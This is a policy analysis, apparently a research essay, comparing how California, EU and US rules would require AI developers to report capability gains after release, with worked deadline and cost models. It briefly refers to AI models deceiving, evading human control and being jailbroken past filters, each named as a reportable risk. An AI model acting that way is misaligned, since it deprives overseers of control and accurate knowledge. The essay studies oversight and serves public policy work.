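The model, scaffold and test score are identical in the first three rows, but the developer's duty depends on whether it offers the scaffold to customers. That makes sense if the duty is meant to inform people about products before they use them, but less sense if it is meant to warn a government about what attackers can do, because an outsider may publish the scaffold for free.

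A scaffold that employees build and keep internal might appear in a large developer's periodic summaries. The outsider's scaffold is the hardest case, because none of the three state laws would require the outsider or the developer to send an incident or release report, even if the outsider emailed the developer a full account of the method on 1 July.

### The case for narrow triggers

Lawmakers had reason to choose releases and incidents as the triggers in SB 53, because a duty to report every worrying discovery might have made the bill harder to pass. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill, over concerns that it was too broadly written and not appropriately risk-based. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower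 than its predecessor", with a very light-touch approach.

Releases and incidents are also easier to identify. A company knows when it launches a product, and a death or a stolen file usually leaves evidence. A capability score is less definite because it depends on how testers obtained it. A duty based on a score would require companies to report future harm that may well never happen.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews each year which models and developers the law should cover. It must consider whether people can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Many triggers based on capability would do badly on all three criteria.

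Perhaps the best argument for incident triggers is that they are easier to enforce. Investigators can examine a disaster even if the developer conceals its model's part in it, whereas a concealed test result may leave no sign outside the company that the test took place. To discover it, a regulator would depend on employees, records it had the power to inspect, or an outsider repeating the test.

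But the same fact makes incident reports less valuable, because a government would already know about an attack that injured 60 people. The incident report might reveal that a particular model was involved, which would help investigators and possibly prevent another attack, but a report on 1 July could have helped prevent this one.

The existing triggers are not especially clear either. Someone has to decide whether a model is "substantially modified", whether deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and whether the facts support a "reasonable belief", and under the FRONTIER Act would also have to decide whether a new feature makes a risk assessment necessary. A rule requiring a report when a model passed a stated score on a stated test could be more precise than any of these, although the test might measure real danger poorly. Clarity is therefore a good reason to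 keep incident reporting, but a weaker reason to rely on it alone.

### California's AB 1

California may revise its law soon. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) attributes the early review, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, to how fast AI is changing.

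Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports AB 1, summarises it in *RTFB* as a tougher SB 53 with real enforcement and "embedded evaluators". AB 1 would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, bringing more models under the law. It would also add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, to the list of catastrophic risks.

Evaluators embedded in a company could make a gain like the one in the example harder to overlook, particularly if the company's own staff found it. The evaluators would be less likely to learn of a scaffold that an outsider built and kept private. The lower threshold would not help by itself, because the model in the example is already large enough for SB 53 to apply.

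Mowshowitz's review discusses "dangerous capability" separately from critical safety incidents, so AB 1 appears to address capabilities more explicitly than SB 53 does. But defining the term would not by itself create a duty to report. To cover the July example, the bill would have to require a developer to report within a set time after discovering a dangerous capability in a model it has already released. Mowshowitz's summary of the main changes mentions no such requirement, so it would be premature to count AB 1 as a capability notification law.

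Legislators can still amend the bill to add such a duty, which might take only a few lines, but Congress could then override it. Newsweek reports that the Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would for three years displace state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and could conflict with some of California's new proposals. The FRONTIER Act's ban has no time limit.

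## Rules triggered by a capability itself

The state laws would not require a report of the July jump from 10% to 60%. The European Union's rules and a bill in the US Congress come closer to requiring a report of the discovery itself. The EU's rules are in force but set no firm deadline for the most relevant report. The US bill, which Congress has not passed, would set a deadline of seven days.

### The EU's two-week notice

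The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes only with the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect across the EU, for example on public health or security. Such a company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the legal condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it (European Commission, *Article 52*).

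The Act requires a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to notify if its model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the European Commission explains in its guidelines that for now only computing power can trigger the notice. This happens when the model's training total passes 10^25 operations, at which point the Act presumes that it has such capabilities, or when a company uses so much computing power to modify somebody else's systemic-risk model that it becomes the provider of the result. The Commission could add tests of capability as triggers through secondary legislation.

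Officials would learn little about danger from the notice, which has to give the estimated computing power to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The developer in the July example would have sent this notice long before the January release, perhaps before training began. A new scaffold uses no training compute, so the jump to 60% would not require a second notice.

Further training can require a notice even if it adds no dangerous capability. A provider that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later used 2 × 10^24 more to improve it would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and have two weeks to notify. A provider that improved its model much more by adding a scaffold would not have to notify.

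The Act comes closest to a capability notification in its procedure for exemptions. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results and expected tool use. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again after "a substantial change in any of the facts" behind the decision. If a provider won an exemption because its model scored 10% when the best models scored 50%, a jump to 60% would very likely be such a change. The guidelines set no deadline for this second notice. The provider might also reply that the best models had since reached 80%, because the Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level and a model can become much more dangerous while still trailing the most advanced ones.

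A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can also become dangerous. The Commission may then designate it as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it. The provider has no duty to tell the Commission or the panel about the change, so designation depends on one of them finding out.

Raising or lowering the compute threshold would not fix this. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and EU governments. With a higher threshold, the Commission would receive fewer notices about unremarkable models, but it would still learn nothing about a new scaffold.

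### When a Model Report needs updating

The more useful European rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. One of its three chapters, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to systemic-risk models. Companies that sign this chapter must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the model's test results, explains how the testers elicited them, and gives a detailed justification for considering the systemic risks acceptable, which specialists often call a safety case. The risks must include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

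A signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined this justification. The chapter gives five examples, and between them they cover all the kinds of post-release gain:

- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance because of more post-training, new tools or a larger amount of inference compute.
- People are using the model, or integrating it into other systems, in materially different ways. A scaffold that an outsider builds could count.
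- Testing methods have materially improved, or something else suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. Better elicitation fits here, although the provision doesn't use the word.
- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
- A condition that the company itself named in advance has come true.

Every Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer in the July example could have written in January that its argument depended on the model completing the simulated attack in less than half of attempts. Once the model succeeded in 60% of attempts, the developer could hardly deny that the condition had been met. If it had instead written something much vaguer, such as "a substantial increase in cyber capability", it would have had plenty of room in July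 to dispute whether the condition had been met.

A signatory cannot easily avoid the duty by not looking for new capabilities. The chapter requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the signatory sets by elapsed time, inference compute, user access or similar measures. It also requires monitoring after release and suggests watching software repositories and public forums. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed. In a full assessment, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have.

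The timing is much less strict. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the change to customers. For any other gain in capability, it should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The AI Office must then receive the update within five business days after it is "confirmed", meaning that the company has given all its internal approvals. The provision does not require the company to tell the AI Office that it has found a problem and started work.

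Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources are unchanged, if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the same one-month exception.

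### The July example under the Code

Suppose an outsider emails the method to the developer on 1 July, and the developer reproduces the 60% result that day. If the developer's January justification relied on the model being poor at network attacks, the developer now has reasonable grounds to think the justification has failed. It must then carry out a full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts of the January one that still hold.

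Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. If the tests take exactly that long and the company approves the report on the day they finish, approval comes on 29 July. The AI Office would receive the report by 5 August, 35 days after the discovery. The report could come sooner if the developer reuses much of its earlier testing, or much later if the company's managers disagree about what the tests mean. A company that sends an interim report without delay may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The chapter allows this delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", so the provision seems intended for launches.

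The developer might also conclude in good faith that it owes no update. Its January justification may have relied on safeguards rather than the model's weakness. If filters block nearly every attempt to use the model to attack a network, the developer can argue that a model more skilled at such attacks is still an acceptable risk behind the same filters. The AI Office would then learn of the 60% figure in the next six-monthly update, provided the model is still among the company's most capable and none of the exceptions applies.

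### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to capability gains. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

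The Act still requires companies that have not signed the Code to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously. The guidelines say that these companies should explain how their own measures achieve this, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and that they may receive more requests for information. But no text requires them to update a Model Report or to deliver it within five business days.

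The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the EU's plan to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems does not directly affect these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first choice and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

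A fine for a late update would be hard to justify except in a serious case. The Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so the Commission would have to establish that the company broke the Act itself, and "a reasonable amount of time" sets no deadline. The Commission could justify fining a company that knew of the 60% and did nothing for six months, but probably not one that spent ten weeks on careful tests.

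Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. People have had the longest to find improvements to these older models, though most of these models are now well behind the best available.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on 25 June 2026, four weeks before the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it lists capabilities among the things a developer must report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes it as covering dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents.

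Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers covered. A covered developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that "reportable activity" has occurred. Three kinds of reportable activity are capabilities:

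- **Cyber operations.** The model could materially enable or accelerate attacks on important software, widely used digital infrastructure, industrial systems or critical infrastructure, at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- **AI research.** The model has, "when unprompted", demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, and the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences could be serious.
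- **Weapons.** The model could materially help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, if those people would otherwise lack the ability and the danger is similarly serious.

The bill also covers a model's attempts to evade human control, theft of model weights, and near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented an incident. Commerce could add other capabilities by regulation.

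The condition "when unprompted" would make the AI research category very narrow. Models do most of their work because somebody asks them to, and every gain from a better prompt is by definition prompted. If employees built a scaffold that let an old model run research projects from start to finish, a lawyer could argue that the model had done nothing unprompted. The cyber and weapons categories do not have this condition.

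#### Whether a capability can "occur"

The bill's wording is hard to apply to an ability that nobody has used, because a capability doesn't occur in the ordinary sense that a theft does. A developer could argue that "activity" which "has occurred" must mean that the model did something harmful, or at least did something outside a test. The bill's title refers to incidents, and Moran described its purpose as informing the government "when something goes wrong".

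The rest of the bill, however, suggests that a capability can be reportable before anyone uses it in an attack. The bill defines reportable activity to include "capabilities that could" enable attacks, which would make little sense if an attack had to happen first. Each report must describe the "incident, behavior, or capability" and give the date on which the developer discovered the relevant information. The bill requires a demonstration for AI research but not for the cyber and weapons categories, so the drafters seem to have accepted other evidence for those two, such as a forecast based on a similar model.

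On this better reading, the developer would have to report the jump to 60%. It knows on 1 July that its model can usually complete an attack on a simulated corporate network. If it reasonably believes that the model could carry out a similar attack on important real systems, its report would be due by 8 July, four weeks before the AI Office would receive its update in the example above. A developer that distrusted the simulation might honestly conclude that the danger was not yet serious and report nothing. Congress could remove most of the doubt about latent abilities by replacing "has occurred" with "has occurred or exists".

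The bill has a larger problem with models that are already dangerous. Commerce would give particular weight to reportable capabilities when choosing which models to cover, so many covered models would have one from the start. Their developers might report it once, soon after the law took effect. If a model then improved from 10% to 60%, it is unclear whether the bill would treat that as a new reportable activity or an update to the old one. The bill requires Commerce to collect supplemental reports as "additional material information" becomes available, which would probably cover the jump, but it sets no deadline for them. It would help to add a clause defining how large a further gain must be to count as a new reportable activity.

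#### Penalties and status

Commerce could impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million for a violation, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offence. If the developer waited until 15 October, when the 2024 Commerce proposal would have let it file, it would be 99 days late and could face a penalty of nearly $200 million. Commerce would have to consider good faith and the gravity of the violation, so the penalty for an honest mistake would presumably be far smaller. But the maximum could still lead a cautious company to report almost everything.

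The bill has made little progress. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) showed it before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with one sponsor and no amendments. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Senator Mark Warner, avoids the problem of the word "occur" by defining an AI safety incident as "an event that materially increases the risk" that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. Publishing a dangerous scaffold can be such an event, even before anyone uses the scaffold. But companies and researchers would share incidents with the government only voluntarily.

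### Ways to write the trigger

The European and American texts rely on different kinds of trigger. A legislature could use a fixed capability threshold, a set increase over the last reported score, the failure of a safety case, or the judgement of experts. All four would probably trigger notification after a jump as large as the one in July, but each gives the wrong result in other cases. The numbers below are invented and all refer to the simulated network attack.

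#### A fixed threshold

A rule could require a report when a model first succeeds in 50% of attempts. Everyone would know the threshold in advance, and a developer could apply it without a theory of risk. But the rule would require a report for a rise from 49% to 51% and not for one from 10% to 49%. It also wouldn't require another report if the model then rose from 51% to 95%. The Code addresses this last problem by requiring companies to define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A rule with thresholds at 25%, 50% and 75% would work in the same way.

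Chance strongly affects test results near the threshold. If a model's true success rate is 45% and testers make 20 attempts, it will score 50% or more about 41% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% will score below 50% about a quarter of the time. A developer that wanted to avoid a report could make few attempts or use a small token budget. The rule would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and the token budget, or at least set a minimum for each.

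#### A set rise

A rule could instead require a report whenever the score rises by at least 20 percentage points. It would cover a rise from 10% to 45%, which a 50% threshold would miss.

The rule should measure the rise from the model's score at release, or from its score in the last urgent notice if there has been one. Suppose improvements take the model from 10% to 28%, then to 46%, then to 64%. If each score is compared with the previous test, every rise is 18 points and the developer never has to report, although the model is now more than six times as successful. Comparing with the last reported score usually fixes this, because 46% is 36 points above the 10% in the January report. But if the developer also files a routine report every six months, and one follows each improvement, each routine report resets the baseline and the rule never applies.

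Measuring increases in percentage points also understates gains at low scores. A rise from 1% to 10% is only nine points, but it increases an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts from about 10% to 65%. A rule based on ratios would require a report of this rise, but it would also require one when a score doubled from 0.5% to 1%. It would not require one for a rise from 60% to 95%, which makes failure eight times rarer.

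False alarms are common with small tests. If a model's true success rate stays at 30% and testers make 20 attempts each time, the second score will be at least 20 points higher than the first about 11% of the time. A developer that makes ten such comparisons in different areas has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. With 100 attempts each time, the chance of a false alarm on one comparison falls well below 1%, but long attacks with large token budgets are expensive to repeat that often.

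#### A safety case that no longer holds

The Code's trigger depends on safeguards as well as capability. It can therefore cover a jailbreak that exposes a known ability, which a rule based on capability scores would miss. Companies with different safeguards may also have to file different reports about the same capability gain.

Suppose a developer's safety case accepts up to ten successful attacks for every 1,000 attempts by criminals. Its filters let 1% of attempts through, so ten reach the model. At a success rate of 10%, one of those succeeds. If the model becomes more capable and the rate rises to 60%, six succeed, still within the limit. Even a 100% success rate would produce only ten successful attacks, so no gain in capability could invalidate this safety case. The gain still matters, because if somebody later finds a way past the filters, the model will be six times as effective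 as the regulator believes.

Companies also write their own safety cases, which gives them a reason to be vague. A developer that commits to a precise limit must report when the model passes it, whereas one that promises only to keep risk "low" can nearly always claim to have done so. The AI Office can object to a vague Model Report, and it should probably do so at release, before anyone knows which developer will have a problem to report.

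#### Expert judgement

The American bill leaves the decision largely to the developer's judgement of what "could materially enable" an attack. Experts can consider things a score leaves out, such as whether the test resembles real networks or defenders have already fixed the flaws involved. They can also recognise a danger that nobody wrote a test for, like the HAWK attack.

Dangerous discoveries are rare, so even good experts will produce many false alarms. Suppose a company reviews 200 surprising results a year, of which four are truly dangerous. If its experts recognise three of the four and wrongly report 5% of the rest, the government receives about 13 notices, ten of them mistaken. If fear of a penalty leads the experts to report all four dangerous results and 20% of the harmless ones, the government receives about 43 notices and learns of only one more real danger. Experts are also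 likely to be biased against reporting, because they work for the company that a report would harm.

#### Combining them

The table compares three of the rules, using the filters and the limit of ten successes from the example above. It leaves out expert judgement because the answer would depend on the expert.

| What happens | Threshold of 50% | Rise of 20 points since the last report | Safety case that relies on filters |
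|---|---|---|---|
| Score jumps from 10% to 60% | Report | Report | No report |
| Score rises from 10% to 45% | No report | Report | No report |
| Score rises from 48% to 52% | Report | No report | No report |
| Score rises to 28%, 46% and 64%, with a routine report after each step | Report at 64% | No report | No report |
| Score stays at 10%, but a jailbreak gets 20% of attempts past the filters | No report | No report | Report |

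A rule that required a report when any one of these conditions was met would cover every row, but it would also require an unimportant notice about the rise from 48% to 52%. It would still miss an ability nobody had thought to test, so it would also need a clause based on judgement. The rule should rely mainly on numerical thresholds, because a company can dispute the meaning of "materially" for much longer than it can dispute a threshold of 20 points.

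All these rules depend on a test that remains difficult. If the best models score 95%, the test can barely measure further gains, and the regulator will have to replace it. A relative standard, like the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, adjusts automatically, but it can exempt a dangerous old model because newer ones are more capable. That would be reasonable if attackers could freely use the newer models, but less so if those models had strong safeguards and anyone could download the old one.

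### Who has to report

#### The original developer

The original developer is the natural choice to carry a duty to notify, because it usually has the test results, the most powerful version of the model and the staff to understand both. The EU makes the developer responsible for the model throughout its life. The American bill would bind any company that develops or trains a covered model. Either would therefore apply to a developer that learns of a scaffold someone else built.

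#### A company that fine-tunes the weights

In the EU, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original amount, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, such a company would reach the limit with a tenth of the compute it would take a company that knows the original amount.

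Both limits are far above the compute a dangerous modification may need. Wei and colleagues allowed each of their methods eight hours on one high-end chip. At about 10^15 operations per second, that is roughly 3 × 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the lower limit. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently qualify and that the test is forward-looking. They also say the test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A small but dangerous modification could therefore count in principle, but a company would probably rely on the compute limit, especially since the European Commission presents it as the specific condition in its *General FAQ*.

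When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may be responsible. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. This makes sense because the developer can test the modified model before the customer receives it.

The American bill has no compute test for fine-tuners. It would cover a company that "substantially modifies" a covered model in a way that Commerce decides "causes the model to meet a threshold". This comes closer to the real concern, but the definition is flawed because a covered model has normally met a threshold already, and a harmless model that fine-tuning makes dangerous may not be covered when the work begins. Commerce could perhaps fix this in its regulations by setting several thresholds and designating modified models separately.

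#### A company that builds only a scaffold

A company that only builds a scaffold has no duty to report a capability gain under either set of rules. In the EU, it may have duties as the provider of an AI system, but the duties for the model stay with the original developer. Its scaffold involves no training, so the one-third test can never apply. The American bill's definition of modification mentions fine-tuning "or other modification of the weights", and a scaffold does not change the weights.

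The developer has to report the gain if it finds out. The monitoring that the Code requires should eventually uncover the gain if the scaffold is public. But if the company that built the scaffold keeps it private, the developer might see only ordinary-looking requests, and neither would report anything. This is a serious gap, because that company may be the only one that has measured what the scaffold can do.

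A law could close the gap by requiring companies that sell or operate scaffolds to tell the model's developer, or the government, when their own tests show a dangerous gain. Applying this duty to everyone who writes a scaffold would be unwise, since popular scaffolds change more than once a day and most changes have no relevant effect. Limiting it to companies that test for dangerous capabilities would cover those with something to report, but give the others a reason not to test. A legislature could avoid this by applying the duty to scaffold companies above a certain size and requiring them to run a few standard tests. Alternatively, developers could require such notices in their contracts with large customers without a new law.

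#### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights is still subject to the EU's rules. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. A company that uploads its model to somebody else's website remains the provider, rather than the website. A signatory must therefore keep its Model Report up to date even after people have downloaded the weights and it can no longer see how they use the model.

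This duty may end while the danger continues. The Code defines monitoring after release as lasting until the model's "retirement" from the market. A developer that takes down its own copy can argue that it has retired the model, and may then stop looking for new capabilities while other people continue to share and improve their copies. The Code does not specify whether copies on other websites keep the model on the market.

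The American bill does not exempt open-weight models, and no provision ends the duty of a developer that withdraws one. But a developer only has to report what it knows or reasonably believes, and the bill does not require it to monitor anything. A small company that released a model two years ago and no longer works on it might never learn that someone had made it dangerous, and a company that has closed cannot report at all.

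A duty to notify that covered everyone who downloads a model would be impractical to enforce, and most of those people would not know how to test for dangerous capabilities. For an open-weight model that has spread, the EU's scientific panel is a more realistic source of notice because it can alert the Commission without waiting for a company to act. A government could also retest the most widely used open-weight models, using the best scaffolds and token budgets available at the time.

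## How short the deadline should be and when it starts

Even when a duty to notify has a sensible trigger, the report can arrive too late. The AI rules and proposals described so far set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to three months, and those deadlines run from very different moments.

| Time allowed | Rule or proposal | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California's SB 53; the New York and Illinois laws from January 2027; FRONTIER Act (bill) | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
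| 72 hours | New York and Illinois laws; FRONTIER Act | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| 5 days | Palisade Research's 2024 proposal | A major capability improvement; the proposal's summary names no exact moment |
| 5 business days | EU Code of Practice | The company's own approval of an updated Model Report |
| 7 days | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | The developer's knowledge or reasonable belief |
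| 7 days | Future of Life Institute's 2024 proposal | Discovery of unforeseen behaviour |
| 7 days | FRONTIER Act, for outside verifiers | The verifier's decision that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds |
| 2 weeks | EU AI Act | The model passing a compute threshold, or news that it will |
| 15 days | SB 53 | Discovery of an incident |
| A quarter | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act summaries; the 2024 Commerce proposal | The calendar |

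Apart from the quarterly reports, only the five-day and seven-day deadlines could apply to the July jump from 10% to 60%. The other deadlines depend on an incident or a compute total.

Some of these periods aren't completely fixed. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House bill, would let the Commerce Department set a period shorter than seven days. Commerce would also have to require "expedited reporting" of any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill doesn't specify how fast that is. Under the FRONTIER Act, another U.S. House bill, a developer would need Commerce's agreement to submit the summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. SB 53 has no such condition.

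### When the clock starts

Suppose the test on 1 July consisted of only ten attempts, and the model succeeded in six. The January figure of 10% came from a much larger test. If the success rate were still 10%, the model would succeed six or more times in only about one in 7,000 such tests, so luck is not a serious explanation.

The first result might be a mistake. The agent may have found the solution on the web, as Liu and Han's agents often did, or somebody may have loaded an easier version of the simulated network. Staff read the logs, repeat the test with 100 attempts, and get 60% again on 6 July. They then try the model on networks with better defences. By 10 July the head of testing believes the model could break into a real company's network. The developer's safety committee meets on 29 July and formally finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

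The table shows when a report would be due, depending on which of these events starts the clock.

| Start of the clock | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First surprising score, 1 July | 2 July | 4 July | 8 July | 16 July |
| Repeated result, 6 July | 7 July | 9 July | 13 July | 21 July |
| Reasonable belief in a real danger, 10 July | 11 July | 13 July | 17 July | 25 July |
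| Formal finding, 29 July | 30 July | 1 August | 5 August | 13 August |

If a company makes its formal finding 28 days after the first score, a 15-day deadline that starts with the score expires 16 days before a 72-hour deadline that starts with the finding. The starting point therefore matters more than the choice between five days and seven, and a legislature that sets only the length leaves the more important decision to the company.

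None of the four starting points is ideal. The first score is the easiest to prove, because the test software records the time. But every broken test would start the clock, and staff might run fewer tests to avoid the paperwork. Waiting for a repeated result would rule out most of the broken tests, but the company chooses when to repeat a test and could delay the start of the clock by putting it off.

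If the deadline starts at reasonable belief, a company can't postpone it by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, because a court can ask what a sensible person with the same facts would have believed. It is less clear whose belief counts. An engineer may be convinced on 2 July, the head of testing on 10 July and the lawyers later, and the AI Incident Reporting Act refers only to what the "developer" knows or believes. It also matters what the belief is about. By 6 July the company can hardly doubt that the score has risen, but it can still honestly doubt that real networks are in danger.

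Starting the deadline at the formal finding will lead to the fewest errors, but it gives the company the most control over the start date. The EU Code's five-day period has this weakness.

The same problem arises in European cybersecurity law. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products such as software and connected devices, starts its clock when a manufacturer "becomes aware" that attackers are exploiting a flaw. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission's July guidance says this happens after an initial assessment, once the manufacturer has "a reasonable degree of certainty". Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that companies should read the phrase as they would in EU guidance on personal data breaches. Under that standard, the clock in the July example would probably start on 6 July if the report concerned the score, and on 10 July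 if it concerned the danger.

Even a well-defined starting point is hard to enforce if nobody records the date. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, the EU's reporting website has no working field for the date on which a company became aware of an exploited flaw, so companies have to prove it from their own files. An AI rule could avoid this problem with little extra work by requiring developers to keep a dated log of surprising test results, including those they dismissed and their reasons.

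### A simple model of the deadline

A longer deadline allows more checking and so reduces false alarms, but it also adds days when attackers may be using a new capability that defenders don't know about. The model below illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers.

Let T be the number of days a developer spends checking before it reports. Each day of delay costs h. A false alarm costs F, which includes the officials' wasted time and the damage to the company. If the developer reports at once, a share q of its reports will turn out to be false. Checking reduces that share to q·exp(−T/τ), where τ is the number of days it takes to cut the share to about 37% of what it was. The expected cost of a report is then

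hT + Fq·exp(−T/τ).

Another day of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more in false alarms than it costs in delay. At T days, checking saves (Fq/τ)·exp(−T/τ) per day. Setting this equal to h and solving for T gives the best deadline:

T = τ·ln(Fq/(hτ)), or zero if that is negative.

In every row of the table, half of all immediate reports would be false (q = 0.5).

| Case | h | F | τ | Best deadline | False reports at that deadline |
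|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 60 | 3 days | about 7 days | 5% |
| Delay is more dangerous | 5 | 60 | 3 days | about 2 days | 25% |
| The first notice is only provisional | 1 | 12 | 3 days | about 2 days | 25% |
| Dangerous delay and a provisional notice | 5 | 12 | 3 days | at once | 50% |
| Checking is very slow | 1 | 60 | 30 days | at once | 50% |

In the starting case, an immediate report has an expected loss of 30, a report after 7 days about 9.9, and one after 15 days about 15.2. The loss changes very little near the best deadline, at 10.7 for five days and 11.1 for ten. If these numbers are roughly right, the choice between Palisade's five days and the House bill's seven hardly matters. Under the 2024 Commerce proposal, a developer that made a discovery would have waited about 45 days on average for the quarter to end and another 15 for the filing date, for a total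 expected loss of about 60.

A slower check justifies a longer deadline only up to a point, which explains the last row. With the other numbers as in the starting case, the best deadline rises to about 11 days when τ is also about 11 days, then falls as τ increases further, because each extra day of a very slow check removes too little doubt to be worth the wait. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in their model's attack on a weakened form of AES. If a result like that mattered to public safety, by this calculation it would probably be better to send a notice early and mark it as unconfirmed.

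Companies probably wouldn't choose a good deadline themselves, because a developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm about its own product, while other people suffer most of the harm from delay. In the model, a developer that counted only a tenth of that harm (h = 0.1) but the full cost of a false alarm would want to wait about 14 days instead of 7.

The model assumes that each day of delay does the same harm, but in practice the harm could jump on the day somebody publishes the scaffold. It also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, although officials who receive many of them may stop reading them carefully. It counts delay as harmful even when the alarm is false, and it assumes that the recipient can do something useful with an early warning. It treats the deadline as the day the developer reports, but a conscientious developer might report sooner and a careless one later.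 Most importantly, nobody has measured h, F, q or τ for dangerous AI capabilities. The formula shows whether each should lengthen or shorten the deadline, but it can't justify any particular number of days.

### Short deadlines in drug safety

American drug companies have had both a short deadline and a quarterly report for decades. The federal rule *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) gives a company 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any harm to a patient that is both serious and unexpected. Other cases go into reports due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that.

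A problem is "unexpected" if the drug's current label does not mention it, or mentions only a milder or vaguer form of it. If the label warns only of raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the company must send the urgent report. An AI rule could similarly require an urgent notice for any capability gain well beyond the developer's last published results, and leave the rest for the next periodic report.

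The 15 days run from the company's "initial receipt of the information". The company does not have to decide first whether its drug caused the harm, and a report is not an admission that it did. But when the harm comes to light in a study of a drug already on sale, the company must send an urgent report only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. Capability gains mostly come to light in tests, which are more like studies than like letters from patients, so an AI rule that copied this exception would again make the start of the deadline depend on the developer's judgement.

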